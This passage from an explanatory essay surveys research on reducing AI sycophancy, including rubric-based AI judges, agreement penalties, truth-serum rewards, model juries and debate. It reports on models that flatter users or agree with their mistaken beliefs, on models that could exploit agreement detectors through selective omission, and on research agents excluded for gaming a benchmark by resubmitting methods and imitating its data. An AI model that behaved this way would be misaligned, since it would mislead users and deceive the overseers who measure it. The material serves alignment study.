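In the study with real participants, the researchers also measured how good the purchases were. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. People advised by the model trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.16, which is worse than buying nothing. People advised by the model trained with simulated outcomes averaged 0.43.

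This method adds information, but it suits shopping unusually well because the outcome is easy to see. Suppose the woman with the cold takes her amoxicillin on the third day and feels well by the ninth. Most colds clear up by then without treatment, but she will probably credit the drug. If a company waits a week before asking her to rate the advice, her thumbs-up will be sincere but mistaken. To learn that the drug did nothing, somebody has to compare people who took it with similar people who didn't. A simulated outcome has the same weakness if the world model learned from text by people who credit antibiotics for their recoveries. Liang and colleagues say that outcomes with longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

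### Whether honesty carries over

These methods would be far more useful if a model that learned accuracy on checkable questions stayed accurate on the rest. The evidence so far is mostly discouraging. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* covers several measurable failures, including inconsistency, confirmation bias and giving whatever answer seems most acceptable. When the researchers trained a model on one measure and tested it on another, the training was useless or harmful about half the time. Training on forecasts did make models somewhat less likely to give the most acceptable-seeming answer. But training on the other measures never improved forecast accuracy, and prompts that helped models forecast events were no more likely to help them review academic papers. The researchers describe the study as a first step, not as conclusive.

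Liang and colleagues found better transfer. They trained Llama 3 8B only on shopping conversations, then ran it on TrustLLM, a benchmark of trustworthiness.

| Training | Avoiding false claims (higher is better) | Flattery (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.44 | 0.685 |
| Immediate ratings | 0.43 | 0.700 |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 0.50 | 0.667 |

Every measure improved, but flattery decreased only slightly. Learning to report accurately whether a television has an 8K screen doesn't necessarily teach an assistant to contradict a user about her own opinions. The shopping task gave the assistant little practice at this, since the customers came with requirements rather than mistaken beliefs.

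### Other raters, and better-informed ones

When answers can't be checked automatically, developers could at least choose their raters more carefully. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that users are most biased about answers to their own prompts. If so, having strangers rate the answers would remove that part of the bias. Giving raters more time per answer would make their ratings less hasty. Neither change would correct a mistaken belief that most of the raters share.

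Reference material can stand in for an independent judge by giving raters information they lack. In the earlier example, 30% of raters believed that antibiotics cure colds, raters chose the answer that matched their own belief 90% of the time, and the answer endorsing the false belief won 34% of its comparisons. Suppose the raters first read a page on antibiotics that convinces two-thirds of the believers that they were wrong. Only 10% now hold the belief, the answer endorsing it wins 18% of its comparisons, and the correct answer's lead in reward grows from 0.66 to 1.52. But reference material can also mislead raters when it is wrong. A page on ulcers from 1975 would have persuaded some doubters that stress causes them.

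Expertise helps less where experts disagree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers to score proposals for research projects, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and revise their scores. They then compared the resulting preferences with those of researchers who had not been in the same discussion. Before the discussions, the two sets of preferences agreed 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, they agreed 68% of the time on verdicts in which a researcher had strong confidence.

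Most of that gain came from keeping only the confident verdicts, since agreement over all verdicts was no higher after discussion than before. The 68% figure is also based on only 65 comparisons. Discussion is useful for catching a misread paragraph, but it can't expose an assumption that everyone in the field makes.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If the reward favours agreement, developers could simply subtract the excess. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest subtraction that would do. They consider every policy that agrees with a mistaken user no more often than the starting model did, and pick the one closest, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to what ordinary training would have produced. Developers can reach that policy by running the same training on a corrected reward:

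$$r'(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) - \lambda(x) & \text{if the user is wrong and the answer agrees} \\ r(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Answers that agree with a user who is right keep their full reward. The size of the penalty is

$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $k$ is the optimisation strength, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{kr}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers and corrections. When every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more than every correction, $\lambda$ is 0.5 at any strength. A model that began by agreeing 30% of the time then stays at 30%, whereas ordinary training at strength 2 would have taken it to 54%.

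The penalty shrinks if the reward already strongly favours some corrections. Suppose one correction in a hundred is so well put that it scores 2, while the rest still score 0. The penalty is then 0.29 at strength 2 and zero at strength 4, where the excellent corrections reduce agreement without a penalty.

In an earlier experiment that supports the general idea, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to find markers of flattery inside a reward model. When they penalised those markers, several open models flattered users less. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their own correction, and they warn that any detector of agreement will make errors that training can exploit. For example, a model could learn to endorse a view by choosing what to leave out, which is hard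 to tell from neutrality.

The correction also leaves the original 30% in place. A developer could lower that by subtracting more. The harder problem is that the penalty is meant to apply only when the user is wrong, so an independent judge still has to identify those prompts. Without one, the developer would have to penalise agreement everywhere. If a model agrees 90% of the time with users who are right, and the reward otherwise favours neither agreement nor disagreement, a penalty of 0.5 at strength 2 would lower that rate to 77%. The model would then refuse to endorse a correct view more than twice as often as before.

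### Written rules

Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human ratings with explicit rules or with supervision by other models. In practice, companies often combine the two by giving an AI judge a *rubric*, a written list of what to reward. The judge's ratings then depend on whoever wrote the rubric and on what the judge learned in its own training, neither of which necessarily favours the truth.

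Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how a well-meant rubric can go wrong. They selected 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, from a catalogue of 3,602 because these seemed likely to make an AI judge favour flattering answers. They asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each value and didn't mention sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views, and the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

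Each value also had an opposite rubric that played it down. The researchers then trained 40 copies of Llama 3.2 3B, one per rubric, for 1,000 steps, and counted how often each copy agreed when it should have objected.

| Judge's rubric | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Stresses the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Stresses the opposite | 36.93% |

The gap between the paired rubrics averaged 2.95 percentage points. It had the same sign for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average was still growing at the end, up from 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500.

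These effects are small, even though the researchers looked for values that would cause trouble. When they drew 20 values at random, some rubrics raised flattery and others lowered it. The model was small and agreed inappropriately in well over a third of cases even with a neutral judge, so the rubrics explain little of its flattery. Still, the experiment shows that a model can be pushed to agree without a human rater if the rules reward agreement. A company that wants a supportive assistant would have to say in the rubric that support includes correcting mistakes, and the judge would still have to recognise them.

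### AI judges on questions without a key

An AI judge may well correct a medical error that raters miss, such as the belief that amoxicillin treats a cold. Harder questions are a better test of whether it can replace an expert. *TASTE* compares models' choices between proposals with researchers' choices. After filtering the researchers' verdicts, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher clearly preferred one proposal. They estimated that other researchers would make the same choice 77% of the time. The best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researcher in 60% of pairs, and the others ranged down to about 41%. Choosing at random would usually score between 40 and 60% on 92 pairs.

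Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite the rubric's instructions. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A judge that prefers whatever best fits the wording of a request will be bad at preventing flattery.

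Other studies are more mixed. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas from 12 fields, and their scores correlated at 0.57 with one another. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59, so it agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. It fell short only on soundness, the quality closest to whether an idea is right. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared ratings from older models, such as DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 25,139 expert ratings and found only weak agreement. Those models also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 in DeepSeek R1's case, but the expert ratings did not support this. This looks like AI judges favoring AI ideas, which would be a serious flaw in a judge that grades another model's answers.

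All these studies score a judge by how well it matches experts, so none of them could detect a judge that was right where the experts were wrong.

### What changes when failure can be measured

AI systems have done much better at a related task in which a benchmark measures success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including sycophancy. The agents worked in groups of five for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and comparing scores. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general ability.

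The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On average they beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because only the agents could revise a method after seeing its score.

Sycophancy was the hardest fault to fix. The best method closed 26% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, compared with 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). Chen and colleagues also monitored 1,601 runs and excluded 2.4% for cheating. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others had built training data to imitate the benchmark.

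These agents had different help from the models on *TASTE*. They could propose a bad idea, watch it fail and try another, so they didn't need good judgement at the start. They could tell whether an idea had failed by using the benchmark, whose makers had decided in advance which users were mistaken. The agents' work covers only the kinds of flattery for which someone has already made those decisions.

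### Paying for surprising answers

Economists have long tried to get people to answer honestly when nobody can check their answers. Drazen Prelec introduced one method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, in a 2004 paper. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how many of the others will give each answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

Suppose a user presses a wrong view on a group of respondents. All of them predict that 70% will give in, and in the event 55% do. An answer scores the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

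$$\text{giving in: } \ln\frac{0.55}{0.70} = -0.24 \qquad\qquad \text{holding firm: } \ln\frac{0.45}{0.30} = +0.41$$

A majority vote would have rewarded giving in, but here giving in loses because it was less common than expected. The full score adds a term for prediction accuracy, which is zero for an exact prediction and negative otherwise. That term is −0.05 for everybody, so the totals are −0.29 for giving in and +0.36 for not giving in.

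The method favours honesty because people treat their own view as evidence about others. Someone who believes antibiotics don't cure colds will guess that this belief is more common than the average respondent guesses. She therefore expects her view to be surprisingly common, and expects to earn the most by reporting it.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, turned this into a reward for language models. In place of respondents, they use 64 answers that one model gives to the same true-or-false question after a user has stated an opinion. Each answer comes with a predicted percentage, and training favours the highest-scoring answers. The method uses no rater or answer key.

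They tested the method on SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, using 100 questions it had not seen in training. After training, the share of answers changed by the user's opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. When the same training used an answer key as the reward, the share was 5%, so the key gave no clear advantage on this test. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples with known answers did slightly better, at 1%, with about one-eightieth of the computation.

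The result didn't carry over well to other models. In three of the four others, the share of changed answers stayed about the same or rose slightly. In the fourth it fell by nine points, but the researchers had used the answer key to choose which version of that model to keep. All five models held out longer when a simulated user kept up the pressure over several turns, though the improvement was statistically significant for only three.

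It is also unclear why the method works when it does. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large enough group, giving in scores lower on average than answering honestly, but not that training will make a model more honest. Rewarding only the accuracy of the predictions reduced flattery nearly as much as the full score, which their theory can't explain. A related method with stronger guarantees of honesty didn't reduce flattery at all, while one with weaker guarantees did. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rarer answers causes the reduction.

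Even a perfect version of this method would recover only what the model believes. If a chatbot from 1975 blamed ulcers on stress in all 64 of its answers, and had predicted exactly that, no answer would be surprising, so every answer would score zero and training would change nothing. A model that always stated the opposite of its beliefs would score as well as an honest one, but this doesn't happen in practice because models start out mostly honest. So the method suits cases where a model knows that antibiotics don't cure colds but tells the user they do, and it can't help where the model is sincerely wrong.

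### Agreement between different models

A group of different models might do better, because one may know what another doesn't. Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answers by how well they help predict another model's answers, again without an answer key. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and used a much weaker model, Mistral 7B, as the judge. Across 85 subjects, the larger versions scored higher, and answers tended to be more accurate in subjects with higher scores. A weak judge could therefore tell good answers from worse ones to some extent, though the researchers partly used model size as a proxy for answer quality.

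Simply counting votes is riskier. Mytsyk and colleagues cite a warning by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues (2026) that consensus is not verification, because polling models did not consistently improve accuracy and could amplify misconceptions the models shared. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) seems to contradict this. In that study, one strong model produced 12 candidate answers to each reasoning problem, and several different models chose among them by consensus. This beat both a single AI judge and the strong model's most frequent answer on every benchmark. On the benchmark with the widest margin, consensus was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the most frequent answer.

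Whether the models make the same mistakes explains both findings. The jury worked because different models tended to get different problems wrong, and the mistakes they shared limited its accuracy. Models often make independent slips in a long calculation, but they share popular misconceptions about health because they were all trained on similar text.

Letting models talk to each other can make their judgments worse. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) followed groups of small models, with up to 9 billion parameters, as they exchanged views on factual claims. Some groups became confident in false claims, and it made little difference who talked to whom. The researchers suggest testing a pair of models on claims known to be false before trusting a larger group, but this test again requires somebody who knows the answers.

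### Debate

Debate is one of the older ideas for scalable oversight, which the UK's AI Security Institute defines as correctly rewarding intended behaviour even when people can't efficiently judge it. Two models argue opposite sides of a question and answer each other's arguments, and a judge picks the winner. The winner gets the reward, so each model gains by exposing whatever the other has hidden or invented.

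Debate leaves the judge with less to check, even though he knows no more than before. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, raters in the reading task had three minutes for a passage of nearly 4,000 words. A lone model could invent a quotation that the raters might not check. In a debate, the opponent can point out that the quotation isn't in the passage, and the judge can confirm this with one search. A long dispute can narrow this way to a single claim that he can settle.

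The outcome then depends on whether the judge settles the dispute correctly. Suppose a model earns 1 for winning a debate and 0 for losing, can choose its side, and starts out choosing the true side half the time. If the true side wins 60% of debates, training at an optimisation strength of 10 makes the model choose it 88% of the time. If the true side wins only 45%, because the false one is easier to make attractive, the same training makes the model choose the true side only 27% of the time. Training can therefore turn a judge's slight bias, toward truth or away from it, into a strong preference in the model. In the trial Socrates imagined, which was also a debate, the doctor could answer the cook but lost because the children judging them couldn't check what either said.

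*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* offers some evidence that debate helps an AI judge. The debate-based design stood out among about a dozen for grading answers to difficult conceptual questions, and its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.595. The researchers don't know whether that correlation would hold if a model were trained against the judge, which is where the earlier experiments with weak judges went wrong.

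A debate between two models can stand in for an independent judge only if the evidence for the decisive point exists and the person judging the debate can verify it. In 1975, a debate about the cause of ulcers would have forced one model to argue for an infection, which a vote or a friendly discussion would not have done. But that model could only have cited what doctors had already written, and nobody had yet grown the bacterium from a patient's stomach.
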